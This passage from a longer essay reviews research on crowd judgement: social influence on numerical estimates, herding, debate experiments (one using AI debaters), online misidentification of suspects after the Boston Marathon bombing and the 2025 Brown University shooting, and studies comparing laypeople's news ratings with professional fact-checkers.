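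The crowd's error fell slightly, especially when students saw the mean. This was partly luck, because for all six questions the ordinary mean was too high and the geometric mean too low, so showing students the ordinary mean pulled their estimates up towards the truth. Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015), in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, confirmed this drift in the same data. When students saw all the individual estimates instead, the spread shrank by about a third and the centre stayed the same.

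### A network with no centre

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They asked 1,360 people to estimate quantities such as the calories in a meal or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. Most of them worked in networks of 40. Each person gave a private answer and then had two chances to revise it, each time after seeing the average answer of the people they were connected to. In 13 decentralised networks, everybody had four connections. In 13 centralised networks, one person was connected to all the others, who saw only that person's answer. The remaining 320 people revised their answers without seeing anybody else's.

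Becker and colleagues measured errors in standard deviations of the first answers to compare different questions. In the decentralised networks, the error of the group's mean fell from 0.70 to 0.62, and it fell in 12 of the 13 networks. The average individual's error fell from 0.99 to 0.76. Among people who revised alone, the error of the mean hardly changed (0.69 to 0.68), so the chance to revise does not explain the improvement.

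If everybody had moved equally far towards their neighbours, the mean would have stayed roughly where it was. But people with worse first answers revised more, even among people whose first answers were equally far from their neighbours' average, so the more accurate people had more effect on the result. Madirolas and de Polavieja found something similar in the Zürich data. The border between Switzerland and Italy is 734 kilometres long. The geometric mean of the whole crowd's estimates was 302 kilometres, while that of the students who had resisted influence was about 714.

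In the centralised networks, the result depended on the person in the middle. The group's error fell from 0.56 to 0.32 when that person's answer was on the same side of the group's mean as the truth, and rose from 0.84 to 1.01 when it was on the other side. The central person could help without being accurate. If the truth is 100 and the group's mean is 80, somebody who guesses 150 is further off than the group but still pulls it in the right direction. It would not have been easy to choose a good person for the middle, since people who did well on one type of question were hardly more likely to do well on another.

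The shape of the network alone cannot explain why the two experiments disagree. In Zürich, everyone received the same information about everyone else, so those groups had no centre either. The results may differ partly because an improvement of 0.08 standard deviations is easy to miss.

### Skewed guesses and influential people

Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, argue that the network matters only in combination with the guesses people start with. Their model describes a group's final estimate as

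final estimate = ω × (one influential person's guess) + (1 − ω) × (mean of all the guesses)

The number ω measures centralisation, from 0, where everybody counts equally, to 1, where one person decides. The influential person is a random member of the group.

Suppose the truth is 100 and ω is 0.5, so the final estimate lies halfway between the leader's guess and the mean. Group A guesses 60, 70, 80, 90 and 300. Group B guesses 60, 70, 80, 90 and 180. Both sets are skewed to the right, with four guesses below the truth and one far above it.

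| Leader's guess | Final estimate, group A | Final estimate, group B |
|---|---|---|
| No leader | 120 | 96 |
| 60 | 90 | 78 |
| 70 | 95 | 83 |
| 80 | 100 | 88 |
| 90 | 105 | 93 |
| The highest guess | 210 | 138 |

In group A, four of the five possible leaders bring the estimate closer to the truth than the plain mean is. In group B, every leader makes the estimate less accurate. Most guesses in a right-skewed set lie below the mean, so a random leader usually pulls the estimate down. This helps group A, whose mean is too high, and harms group B, whose mean is already slightly too low.

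The model scores influence by how often the group ends up closer to the truth, but a group can often end up closer even as its average error grows. In group A the plain mean is off by 20, while the final estimates under the five possible leaders are off by 26 on average, because the person who guessed 300 pulls the group so far from the truth. In any group, choosing a leader at random can never reduce the average error, because the final estimates under all the possible leaders average out to the plain mean.

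Almaatouq and colleagues tested the model by reanalysing four published experiments with 2,885 participants. They scored each task by whether a bell curve or a curve with a long right tail fitted the first guesses better. After people had seen each other's answers, decentralised groups had smaller errors on tasks where the bell curve fitted better, and centralised groups had smaller errors on tasks where the long-tailed curve did. The centralised groups could not have had smaller average errors if their leaders had been random, so people with wild guesses presumably had less influence than others.

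This partly explains the conflict. The students in Zürich were in decentralised groups and their guesses had very long tails, the combination in which Almaatouq and colleagues would expect the least benefit. Becker's participants estimated both counts, such as the number of sweets in a jar, which produced skewed guesses, and percentages, which can't run into the thousands. In the decentralised networks, the error of the mean fell by about 0.10 standard deviations on the percentage questions and by less than 0.04 on the counts. This difference is suggestive, not conclusive, because there were only six or seven networks for each kind of question. Lorenz and colleagues also scored their groups by the geometric mean, which had already removed most of the error caused by huge guesses and left less for influence to correct.

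*Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) had already found, in a mathematical model, that a crowd's initial diversity and accuracy determine whether influence helps, and called the question of whether influence is good or bad overall "ill-defined". That seems right for numerical estimates. Unfortunately, somebody who doesn't know the answer usually can't tell whether the mean is too high or too low. Almaatouq and colleagues suggest judging this from past results on similar questions, which works only for a group that keeps facing the same kind of question.

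### Herding

In Zürich everybody answered at the same time, but online people usually answer one after another, and the order can matter a great deal. Economists have shown since the early 1990s that even sensible people can reach a wrong answer by copying one another. In a simple version of the argument, people vote in turn on whether a claim is true. Each person has private evidence that points to the right answer 60 per cent of the time, and sees all the earlier votes but not the evidence behind them.

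1. The first person has only their own evidence and follows it.
2. The second person can infer the first person's evidence from the vote. If their own evidence agrees, they vote the same way. If it conflicts, the two pieces cancel out, and we can assume that they follow their own.
3. If the first two votes agree, the third person knows of two pieces of evidence on that side and has at most one on the other. They vote with the first two whatever their own evidence is.
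4. The fourth person realises that the third vote contains no new information. They are in the same position as the third person and make the same choice, as does everybody after them.

If the first two votes disagree, they cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first. The first two votes are both right 36 per cent of the time and both wrong 16 per cent of the time. The group therefore settles on the right answer in 36 of every 52 cases in which a herd forms, or 69 per cent, however many people vote. Following the herd is reasonable for each person, but a thousand votes may then reflect the evidence of only two people. A secret vote among 101 people with evidence of the same quality would be right about 98 per cent of the time.

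People may also copy others because they dislike standing out. *A normative theory of luck* distinguishes this motive from the belief that others know more, and notes that either can make a popular choice look better than people privately think it is. This can also happen when strangers online try to identify a suspect.

Herding is hard to detect in real votes, because good comments attract votes anyway. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) therefore ran a large randomised experiment on a website similar to Reddit, where users vote comments up or down. According to Simoiu and colleagues, seeing earlier ratings significantly biased the ratings people gave, and the resulting herding affected the comments' overall scores. A comment has no true score, so this is evidence that votes influence later votes, but it doesn't measure any loss of accuracy. The same limitation applies to an experiment by Salganik,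 Dodds and Watts (2006), in which over 14,000 people could download unfamiliar songs. When participants could see what others had downloaded, the songs' success became more unequal and harder to predict, although the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well.

*Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (Salahshour, Bhargava and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that did have a true answer. In it, 600 people in groups of four estimated a room's temperature over 25 rounds. Everyone saw an accurate thermometer, which they had been told might be unreliable. From the second round, they also saw the other members' previous estimates. In some groups, the software altered those estimates by a small random amount, separately for each reader. In others, it altered each estimate once, before storing it, so all readers saw the same wrong number.

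The groups with errors in the shared record spent more rounds clustered around a wrong temperature because their errors cancelled less, not because their members followed one another more closely. In a group of four, each person reads three estimates, so altering the estimates separately for each reader produces 12 independent errors, which largely cancel. Altering the stored estimates produces only four, and the variance of their average is three times as large. A running consensus is also a shared record, so everyone who consults it sees the same mistake.

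### Discussion and debate

People who talk to each other exchange reasons as well as answers, and a good reason can persuade a majority when a number alone would not. But talkative or stubborn people can also dominate a discussion, so *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) treats informal discussion as a centralised network and concludes that its effect depends on the first guesses in the same way. Discussion should therefore sometimes do better than an exchange of numbers and sometimes worse.

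Unequal influence helps a group if the more skilled members have more of it. In simulations, *Dynamical networks of influence in small group discussions* found that a plain average was more accurate than discussion when members were about equally skilled. When good and bad performers were mixed, discussion was more accurate in the long run, because members gradually learned whom to follow. That requires repeated questions with feedback, and people whose skill carries over from one question to the next. Becker's participants would have had little to learn about whom to follow.

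On questions with a fixed set of options, discussion may strengthen whatever most people already think. Simoiu and colleagues describe experiments by Koriat (2015) in which group discussion improved accuracy when individuals were right more often than chance and reduced it when they were right less often. A majority vote has the same weakness, so discussion does not obviously help with questions that mislead most people.

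One proposed remedy is to hold separate small discussions and combine their results. Navajas and colleagues (2018) state their main finding in their title, *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*. A likely advantage is that a dominant speaker can mislead only one group, so the errors of different groups can still cancel out.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of hearing arguments from the effect of discussing them. Its 507 human participants chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technical development, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. By design, about half began with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Some then read a debate between two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, each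 defending one of the statements. Others questioned a single copy that argued for one statement, sometimes the false one.

Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Questioning a single advocate did not help (51.3 per cent before and 48.8 after), perhaps because there was no opponent to point out the weaknesses in a false argument.

In another condition, participants read the debate and then discussed it for three to ten minutes in groups of two to four, with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy rose from 52 per cent to 63.0 per cent after they read the debate and changed little after the discussion, when it was 62.2 per cent. When Carro and colleagues combined participants' judgements after the debate by majority vote, without discussion, the groups were 62.5 per cent accurate. Giving more weight to confident participants raised this to 65.3 per cent. The same two methods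 gave 43.1 and 45.8 per cent when applied to judgements made before the debate.

The majority vote was barely more accurate than the individual voters, who were right about 61 per cent of the time after the debate. Voting cancels few errors in a small group whose members have all read the same arguments, because they make many of the same errors. The discussions were also short, and Carro and colleagues wrote the true and false statements themselves without having specialists check them.

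## Online searches for suspects after attacks

When people go online to work out who committed an attack, nobody sets the question, limits the answers to two or counts the votes, as Carro and colleagues did in the debate experiment. Users choose their own evidence, name anyone they like and read each other's guesses as they go. They have no rule for combining the guesses or for deciding that a question is settled. Much of this happens on Reddit, a site made up of forums that volunteers moderate. Reddit's best-known failure in such a search followed the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing.

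### Boston, hour by hour

Two bombs exploded near the finish line of the Boston Marathon at 2:49 pm on Monday 15 April 2013, killing three people and injuring 264. The next day a Reddit user opened a forum for finding the bombers, and by Wednesday more than 3,000 people had joined it. According to KPBS's *Social Media's Rush To Judgment In The Boston Bombings* (2013), people on Reddit and similar forums combed through the many photographs from the scene for anyone who looked suspicious, such as people carrying backpacks. Two teenage runners whose pictures they had studied, neither of whom was involved in the attack, appeared on the front page of the New York Post under the headline "Bag Men".

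At 5:10 pm on Thursday the FBI released images of two suspects, partly to damp down such rumours, but this didn't work at first. Sunil Tripathi, a 22-year-old student at Brown University in Providence, Rhode Island, had been missing since 16 March. *Rumors, False Flags, and Digital Vigilantes* (Starbird, Maddock and colleagues, 2014) recounts that at 7:39 pm a former classmate tweeted that he looked like the second suspect, and a Reddit thread soon took up the idea. Very early on Friday somebody posted photographs of Tripathi and the suspect side by side, according to WWNO's *The Anatomy Of A Reddit Rumor* (2013). Tripathi's family had spent a month publicising his disappearance, which is probably why anyone thought to compare his face with the suspect's.

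The case against Tripathi consisted of a resemblance to a grainy picture and an unexplained absence. Suppose one young man in a thousand looked as much like the picture as he did, and 300,000 young men lived within reach of Boston. About 300 of them would then fit, so the resemblance would give each roughly one chance in 300 of being the suspect. The absence added little, since people go missing for many reasons and he had vanished a month before the attack. A crowd that compares thousands of faces with a blurred image will almost certainly find a good match, whether or not the right face is among them.

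Between 8 pm and 2 am, Twitter users linked Tripathi to the bombing only one to three times a minute, mostly as speculation. His family had set up a Facebook page in the hope that he would see it, but it received angry messages, and the family took it down shortly after 10 pm. That night the real bombers killed a police officer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and then fought a gun battle with police in nearby Watertown. Reddit users listened to the police radio on scanners and typed out what they heard.

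At about 2:43 am a Twitter user wrote that Boston police had named two suspects, and that the second was Tripathi. WWNO reports that the user claimed to have heard this on a scanner. Seven minutes later another user posted the same two names in almost the same words. Between 2:40 and 3 am, false tweets about Tripathi rose from 40 to 4,690 per ten minutes.

There is no record of the police mentioning Tripathi. Somebody did spell out the other surname on the police radio that night, but it belonged to a man who had no part in the attack. Anyone who checked the recording might therefore have heard one of the two names, which perhaps made the claim about the other more believable.

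The scanner report probably came from the Reddit thread's own speculation, which was already hours old, since the police never spoke the name. But to people who had followed the thread, it must have looked like independent confirmation. Journalists did not start the claim, as International Business Times' *The Sunil Tripathi Saga Is Not A Lesson About Police Scanners* points out, but some repeated it and so became another apparent source. Thousands of messages that all copy one report count as only one judgement, which in this case was wrong.

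Tripathi's sister received more than 58 calls from the media between 3 and 4:11 am, and news trucks arrived at the family's home. Corrections had begun to overtake the rumour by the time the FBI and news outlets named the brothers Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev, at around 6:40 am. This was eleven hours after the classmate's tweet and four hours after the scanner claim. The official names ended the rumour within a few more hours. The following Monday, Reddit's general manager apologised for "online witch hunts and dangerous speculation". Tripathi's body was found the next day; he had died weeks before the marathon.

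### How corrections compared with rumours

Some researchers had hoped that a crowd of this kind would correct itself. After the 2010 earthquake in Chile, Mendoza and colleagues found that Twitter users questioned false rumours more often than true ones, posting about one correction for every tweet that spread a falsehood. Starbird and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 10.6 million tweets from the six days after the bombing. They classified each distinct tweet about three false rumours as misinformation, correction or other.

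| False rumour | Tweets spreading it | Tweets correcting it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| An eight-year-old girl died while running the marathon | 90,668 | 2,046 | 44 to 1 |
| US special forces or security contractors were behind the attack | 3,793 | 212 | 18 to 1 |
| Tripathi was one of the bombers | 22,819 | 4,485 | 5 to 1 |

The corrections tended to rise and fall with each rumour, but later and at a much lower level. Corrections of the story about the girl peaked within about an hour of the story, then faded while it kept circulating. The rumour about special forces and contractors came back after the police had caught the surviving brother. The people who corrected it seem to have had little effect because they criticised the speculation among themselves rather than talking to those who believed it.

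The ratio for Tripathi looks better than the others, but many of the corrections came after the question of his guilt was settled, from users discussing the lessons of the night. Before then, the ratio was presumably worse than five to one.

The figures may also make the crowd look worse than it was. Starbird and colleagues found their rumours by looking for prominent themes in the data, and a rumour that users refuted within minutes would hardly have stood out. Their search for the third rumour caught only tweets containing "Sunil" or "Tripathi", so it missed any reply that said only that the police had named nobody. Tweet counts also don't measure belief, since a reader who doubts a story may ignore it.

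A later study in *Natural Hazards* of two false rumours from the marathon and two from Hurricane Sandy has the same problem. Security Magazine's *During Disasters, Active Twitter Users Likely to Spread Falsehoods* reports that 86 to 91 per cent of active users spread the falsehoods and that nearly as many did nothing to correct them. People who read a rumour and kept quiet are presumably not counted as active users, so the percentages do not measure how many readers believed the rumours.

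*The Power of the Crowd* (Stöckel, Stöckli and colleagues, 2025) tested whether corrections work on people who do read them, in experiments in Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom with more than 170,000 observations. Users' corrections made false news seem less accurate to readers, but mistaken corrections could do the same to true news. There were signs that readers were swayed by whatever they had read last and did not work through the content. If so, corrections help only to the extent that their writers are right. In the Boston case, very few people were in a position to know the truth at three in the morning.

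### Providence, December 2025

On 13 December 2025 a gunman killed two students and wounded nine other people in an engineering building at Brown University, which Tripathi had attended. He walked away wearing a medical-type mask. The police soon detained the wrong man. They released him late the next day, and Brown University's *Community Advisory* (2025) passed on the state attorney general's statement that "there is no basis" to consider him a person of interest. By then the media had reported his name, and Digital Journal describes a torrent of posts with photographs of someone else with the same name.

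The next day an anonymous account on X posted the name and photograph of a current student beside a police image of the suspect. *Brown University shooting* (Cercone, 2025), an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, describes what followed. The posts drew hundreds of thousands of views. Other users claimed that his gait matched the gunman's, or that the police had named him, which they had not. People then noticed that pages about him had disappeared from the university's website, and commentators with millions of followers treated this as suspicious. *Influencers play detective — and unleash chaos* (Axios, 2025) reports that a senior Justice Department official also joined in.

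According to the student's lawyers, the pages were taken down as a precaution because people were already attacking him online. If that is right, the accusation led to the pages' removal, which then seemed to support the accusation. A few accounts also had far more influence than the rest, as in Becker and colleagues' centralised networks.

On 16 December Peter Neronha, the attorney general, told reporters that if the name were relevant to the investigation, "we would be out looking for that person". Even so, the accusations accelerated, and the student received death threats. In Boston an official announcement had ended the rumour within hours, perhaps because the FBI could name two other people, whereas Neronha could only say that this name was wrong.

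Police identified the gunman on 18 December as Claudio Neves Valente, a former graduate student. DiResta writes in *The Rumor Mill and the Propaganda Machine* that some of the accusers then quietly deleted their posts. The user who had first posted the photographs told the accused student, "I never said it was you." Axios writes that corrections in such cases are rare and seldom spread as far as the original claims. This is a journalist's impression rather than a count, but it fits what Starbird and colleagues measured in Boston.

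That same week, a Reddit user gave the police their breakthrough. On 15 December a man known in court papers as John wrote in the Providence forum that police should look into a grey Nissan with Florida plates, "possibly a rental". Unlike the people comparing photographs, he had met the suspect. *'He blew this case right open'* (Kruesi, 2025) describes how John came across Neves Valente in a bathroom of the engineering building hours before the shooting and noticed that his clothes were wrong for the weather. John later saw him outside, walking up to the Nissan and turning away when he realised somebody was watching.

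Other Reddit users urged John to contact the FBI, and he said that he had. On 16 December an anonymous source also told the police tip centre about the post, according to the police report that the City of Providence (2026) released. Investigators had not yet connected any vehicle to the gunman. NHPR's *How a Reddit post unlocked the investigation into the Brown University shooting* (2025) describes how the post led them back to their surveillance video, where they found a grey or blue Nissan. Cameras that read number plates had recorded the car 14 times, and the plate led to a rental office in Boston, whose records contained Neves Valente's name and driving licence. Video also showed a man talking to the suspect. The police appealed for him to come forward, and he turned out to be John, who recognised the car from their pictures.

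O'Brien (2025), in *How the ‘Reddit Detective Agency’ and surveillance technology helped find the suspect*, gives some credit to the forum's moderators. Harmful accusations were largely absent there, and the chief moderator remembered what had happened to Tripathi. This explanation is plausible, but a local forum also has members who might have seen something, while most people posting on X had not. A rule against accusations isn't enough by itself. The Boston forum had forbidden users to name suspects without evidence, but its moderators left the post about Tripathi up.

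### Leads and verdicts

A crowd needs only one good observation to produce a lead, even if everybody else knows nothing. If 10,000 people hear about an attack and each has a one in 5,000 chance of having seen something useful, the chance that at least one of them did is 1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^10,000, or about 86 per cent. With 1,000 people it would be 18 per cent. Aggregation would do harm here, because hardly anyone in the Providence forum had seen the Nissan, and a majority vote on what the police should look for would probably have left it out.

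Mistakes accumulate too. If one person in a hundred sends in an honest error, the police receive about 100 worthless tips along with two good ones, and cannot tell them apart just by reading them. In Providence, the police used a command centre managed by FBI staff to log the tips, assign them to teams and record what the teams found. A wrong tip handled this way wastes some hours of work, but it does far more harm when a crowd publishes it as the answer.

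Concluding that one person is guilty means ruling out everyone else who might be, which takes evidence that would probably look different if the person were innocent. Evidence multiplies the odds of guilt by its likelihood ratio, the chance of seeing it if the person is guilty divided by the chance of seeing it if they are not. The deletion of a student's web page has a ratio close to 1 and should change nobody's mind, because the university might have deleted the page to protect the student from harassment. A rental record for the car that the witness saw near the building has a very high ratio.

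Police could also ask questions that strangers could not. The accused student's lawyers said they had answered investigators' questions about where he was on the day of the shooting. The first man police detained had a gun, but it did not match the ballistic evidence. Checks like these can clear a person. The crowds on Reddit and X could make few such checks, and nobody there was responsible for recording that a name had been checked and dropped, so each newcomer could raise it again. By contrast, a court had to accept a detective's affidavit before it issued the warrant for Neves Valente, according to the City of Providence's *Mayor Brett Smiley, Law Enforcement Partners Announce Death of Suspect* (2025).

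A secret ballot would not have corrected either search, because voting can cancel individual errors only if the right answer is among the options. Neither student was guilty. The Tsarnaev brothers do not seem to have been on the forums' lists, and according to Brown University's *Following identification of shooting suspect, Brown begins ‘path of repair’* (2025), Neves Valente had had no connection with the university since 2003. Until the police had a name, the evidence against every candidate was insufficient. People who recognized this had little reason to post it, so the most careful people were probably the least visible.

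## How well laypeople judge news when they are asked to

In an experiment, researchers give everyone an article and ask for a rating, so careful people answer too. Participants cannot add suspects of their own, and they usually can't see what anyone else has said. Such experiments are the closest thing we have to a measure of how well a crowd can check news. Because there is no measured correct answer to score the crowd against, researchers use the ratings of professional fact-checkers.

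Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, ran the best-known of these experiments. Facebook supplied 796 articles that its systems had picked out because they covered civic or health topics, looked likely to be false or misleading, or were spreading widely. The researchers removed articles with dead links or no factual claim in the headline or opening sentence, then drew 207 at random from the rest. In February 2020, 1,128 Americans from Mechanical Turk rated 20 articles each. They saw only the headline and opening sentence, and half also saw the publisher's web domain. They spent an average of 36 seconds on each article, so few can have looked anything up.

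Each person used a seven-point scale to answer seven questions about an article, such as whether it was accurate, reliable and unbiased, and the average of those answers was the person's rating. Three freelance fact-checkers answered the same questions about all 207 articles, but only after reading each one in full and researching its central claim.

### How far fact-checkers agree with each other

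The three fact-checkers' ratings had an average correlation of 0.62 with one another. The fact-checkers also classified each article as true, misleading, false or not sure. All three chose the same category for 49 per cent of the articles, two of the three agreed on 42 per cent, and all three differed on the remaining 9 per cent.

The fact-checkers' disagreement doesn't seem to come from carelessness. After a trial round of 20 articles, Allen and colleagues discussed the larger disagreements with the fact-checkers and found that they had reasons for their ratings. Other professionals agree about as much. An earlier comparison of PolitiFact with FactCheck.org, another American fact-checking organisation, found a correlation of 0.66, and another study of well-known fact-checkers found agreement as low as 0.47. Four journalists who rated the same 207 articles for a different team had an average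 correlation of 0.67. But the average of the journalists' ratings had a correlation of 0.81 with the average of the three fact-checkers' ratings, which suggests that much of the disagreement was individual error that averaging cancelled out.

Politics made agreement harder. The fact-checkers' correlation was 0.56 on the 109 political articles and 0.69 on the other 98.

### Small crowds

To find out how large a crowd has to be, Allen and colleagues drew equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans at random from the people who had rated each article, averaged their ratings, and repeated this 1,000 times for each crowd size. The ratings of eight people who had seen the publisher had a correlation of 0.58 with the average of the three fact-checkers, and those of 12 people who had not seen it had a correlation of 0.57. Neither figure was significantly below the fact-checkers' 0.62. A crowd of 22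 who had seen the publisher reached 0.66, significantly above the fact-checkers' figure.

Individual participants often misjudged headlines, so much of the crowd's accuracy came from combining their judgments. Democrats, people who knew more about politics and people who scored well on a test of analytical thinking agreed more with the fact-checkers than others did. Yet a crowd of 26 drawn from only one of these groups did not do significantly better than an ordinary balanced crowd of 26. The main advantage of drawing from these groups was that a crowd about half the size could reach the fact-checkers' benchmark.

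A platform that wants to label articles needs more than a correlation, so Allen and colleagues also calculated the area under the curve (AUC). It was 0.86 for a crowd of 26 people who had seen the publisher. An AUC of 0.86 means that if we randomly pick one article that the fact-checkers rated true and one that they rated false, misleading or impossible to determine, there is an 86 per cent chance that the crowd gave the true article the higher rating. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

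This does not mean that 86 per cent of the crowd's verdicts were right. Turning ratings into verdicts requires a cut-off above which an article counts as true, and the researchers found the best one using the fact-checkers' answers to some of the articles. On the articles they had held back, the crowd's accuracy was between 74 and 83 per cent, depending on how many of the articles had divided the fact-checkers.

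The AUC was between 0.90 and 0.92 on the 102 articles on which all three fact-checkers agreed, but only 0.74 to 0.78 on the 105 that divided them. Allen and colleagues find this reasonable, since nobody should expect a crowd to predict a verdict that the experts dispute. Some of the drop may also come from errors in the fact-checkers' verdicts. A verdict that one expert in three rejects is more likely to be wrong than a unanimous one, so a crowd that judged such an article correctly could be counted as wrong. Still, a platform cannot know in advance which articles would divide the experts, so it would have to accept the crowd's performance on both kinds.

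The researchers could not check how Facebook had chosen the articles, and they admit that the company might have sent easy ones to make crowdsourcing look good. But the crowd did substantially better when they applied the same method to headlines from an older academic study, so Facebook's articles were at least harder than those headlines.

### From agreement to accuracy

Allen and colleagues go further than their data allow when they conclude that a small balanced crowd "can match the performance of fact-checkers researching the full article". So does *Two Fault Lines* (2026), a paper on Community Notes, when it cites their experiment as showing that such crowds can match professionals "on contested political news".

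A crowd whose score is not significantly lower than the benchmark may still be worse. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the crowd of eight ran from 0.51 to 0.65, so its true score could be well below the benchmark of 0.62.

The comparison also gave the crowd an easier target. Allen and colleagues compared the crowd with the average of three fact-checkers, but compared the fact-checkers with one another, one at a time. An average contains less individual error than a single rating does, so it is easier to predict. If the three fact-checkers spread their ratings about equally widely, then

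correlation with one fact-checker = correlation with the average of three × √[(1 + 2 × 0.62) / 3]

This lowers the correlation from 0.58 to 0.50 for the crowd of eight and from 0.66 to 0.57 for the crowd of 22, both below 0.62. Alternatively, we can compare a fact-checker with the crowd's easier target, the average of the three fact-checkers. A fourth fact-checker who agreed with those three as well as they agree with each other would have a correlation of about 0.72 with their average.

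Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021), in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, point out that the fair comparison is in the original paper's appendix. Even 50 laypeople did slightly worse than one fact-checker at matching another fact-checker's judgments, which is still impressive for people who had read two sentences.

The claim about political news has another weakness. The crowd agreed with the fact-checkers about equally well on political and non-political articles. It looked especially good on politics because the benchmark was how well the fact-checkers agreed with each other, and they agreed less on political articles.

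Even when a crowd and a single expert are judged against the same target, only the crowd benefits from averaging, so it can match the expert and still have a larger shared error than experts have. Averaging helps experts too. Among the four journalists, one journalist's ratings correlated at 0.65 with another's, while the average of two correlated at 0.70 and the average of three at 0.73. Resnick and colleagues argue that a platform willing to trust one journalist should also trust a crowd that predicts other journalists' ratings better than that journalist does. This is a good practical argument for using a crowd in place of one journalist, but it doesn't address replacing several.

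None of these figures measures accuracy itself, because two crowds can agree with a fact-checker equally often and still differ in accuracy. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) gives an example that carries over easily to fact-checking. Suppose a fact-checker is right about 90 claims out of 100. A perfect crowd would agree with the fact-checker on 90 claims, but so would a crowd that made the same ten mistakes and ten more of its own, and that crowd would be right about only 80.

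Political leanings may be one source of such shared errors. Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans did, even on nonpolitical articles. Resnick and colleagues found the same among liberals and conservatives. When people only read the articles, a group of about four liberals could predict a journalist's rating as well as a second journalist could, but a group of 18 conservatives could not. The liberals may have been better judges of these articles, or they may have shared a bias with the journalists. Resnick and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

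### Fresh stories from dubious websites

In *Moderating with the Mob*, Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021) tested crowds under harder conditions and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They tracked three groups of websites that earlier research had identified as sources of false stories: left-leaning, right-leaning and those with no clear slant. Each day they took the most popular new article from each group. About 90 Americans and six professional fact-checkers judged each article within 72 hours of its publication. The experiment covered 135 articles and 12,883 lay judgements.

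The team treated the fact-checkers' most common answer as correct. An individual fact-checker agreed with the most common answer of the others 72.8 per cent of the time. *A Modest Ox* (2021), an article by the same team in Tech Policy Press, reports that a crowd's most common answer was correct less than 63 per cent of the time, whether or not the crowd was politically balanced. Crowds of people who knew a lot about politics reached 64 per cent. Most of the machine-learning methods the team tried for combining the answers did no better, but the best two reached 68 per cent, close to the 69.4 per cent that a fact-checker scored on the same articles.

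CSMaP's *Can Ordinary Users Effectively Fact Check Fake News in Real Time?* (2021), an announcement from the team's research centre at New York University, states that ordinary users "cannot effectively identify false and misleading news in real time", compared with professionals. The study's 135 articles are a small sample for such a broad conclusion. Resnick and colleagues calculate that a judge who is right 65 per cent of the time in the long run could easily score anywhere from 57 to 73 per cent on a sample of this size, and the scores of both the crowd and the fact-checkers fall within that range. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the team judged each fact-checker against a smaller panel than the one it used for the crowd. A smaller panel's verdict is noisier, which probably lowered the fact-checkers' score, but the rule for breaking ties may have raised it.

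Suppose the gap is real. The two experiments differed in several ways that could explain it.

| | Facebook's articles | Fresh stories |
|---|---|---|
| Publishers | From reputable to dubious | Dubious only |
| Age when rated | Often months or years | Under 72 hours |
| What laypeople read | Headline and opening sentence | Whole article |
| Professional judges | 3 | 6 |

Readers can often guess that an article is sound because a respectable newspaper published it, but this clue doesn't help when every article comes from a dubious site. Godel's team reports preliminary, unpublished evidence that people judge mainstream news better than news from low-quality sources. In the experiment by Allen and colleagues, showing the publisher raised the crowd's correlation by only 0.03 to 0.06, but readers can also infer the publisher from a headline's tone when it isn't shown.

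Reading the whole article ought to have helped Godel's participants, so it is an unlikely explanation, unless the false articles argued their case well.

The age of the articles may matter most. By the time an article is several months old, other journalists have often confirmed or refuted it, and people who never look it up may have heard the outcome. Within three days there may be nothing to hear. Professionals face the same shortage, of course, but they know how to telephone a source or trace a photograph. (Godel's fact-checkers had to rely on internet research, and the team expects that they would have done better with their usual methods.)

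### The same articles, judged again

Resnick and colleagues could test some of these explanations because they used articles from both experiments, about 370 in total. In March 2020, 54 people from Mechanical Turk (18 liberals, 18 moderates and 18 conservatives) rated how misleading each article was. One group only read the article, a second also had to search for evidence and submit the best link they found, and a third looked at up to four of those links instead of searching. The researchers then scored panels of laypeople and panels of journalists in the same way, by how well their average rating predicted that of a journalist outside the panel.

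| | Only read | Searched | Saw others' links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople needed to equal 1 journalist | 7.7 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Laypeople needed to equal 2 journalists | More than 54 | 7.1 | 13.6 |
| Laypeople needed to equal 3 journalists | More than 54 | 15.2 | More than 54 |
| Correlation between liberals and conservatives | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

(A figure such as 7.7 means a panel of eight for some articles and seven for the others.)

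Eight people who read the whole article did better than 50 people who saw only the headline and opening sentence. Searching helped much more. The average rating of 18 people who had searched correlated at 0.74 with a journalist's rating, while two journalists' ratings correlated at 0.65.

People who saw others' links agreed more with each other, and liberals and conservatives disagreed less. But large crowds of them judged news worse than crowds of people who had searched separately. Resnick and colleagues suspect that seeing the same links led people to make the same errors. This fits the experiments on shared information, in which people who see the same wrong number make similar errors.

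Some of the benefit of searching may have come from differences in who qualified. About 28 per cent of participants assigned to search passed the qualification stage, compared with 41 per cent of those assigned only to read, so the searchers who remained may have been more diligent to begin with. The articles were also weeks or months old when participants judged them. Some participants could presumably find a published fact-check, and agreeing with journalists is easier after reading one.

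On 98 stories from dubious sites, panels of 19 or more laypeople, presumably after searching, predicted a journalist's rating better than three other journalists did, though the journalists also agreed less with each other on these stories. The choice of articles alone therefore does not explain Godel's result well. The lack of research and the freshness of the stories remain plausible explanations. None of the three experiments had people judge the same articles both early and late, which would be needed to separate the effect of freshness from everything else.

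Political articles remained difficult. On the 109 political articles from Facebook's set, about 15 laypeople matched two journalists, but all 54 together could not match three. The sample is small enough that this could be chance, but it fits poorly with the idea that crowds do especially well on politics.

### The wider record

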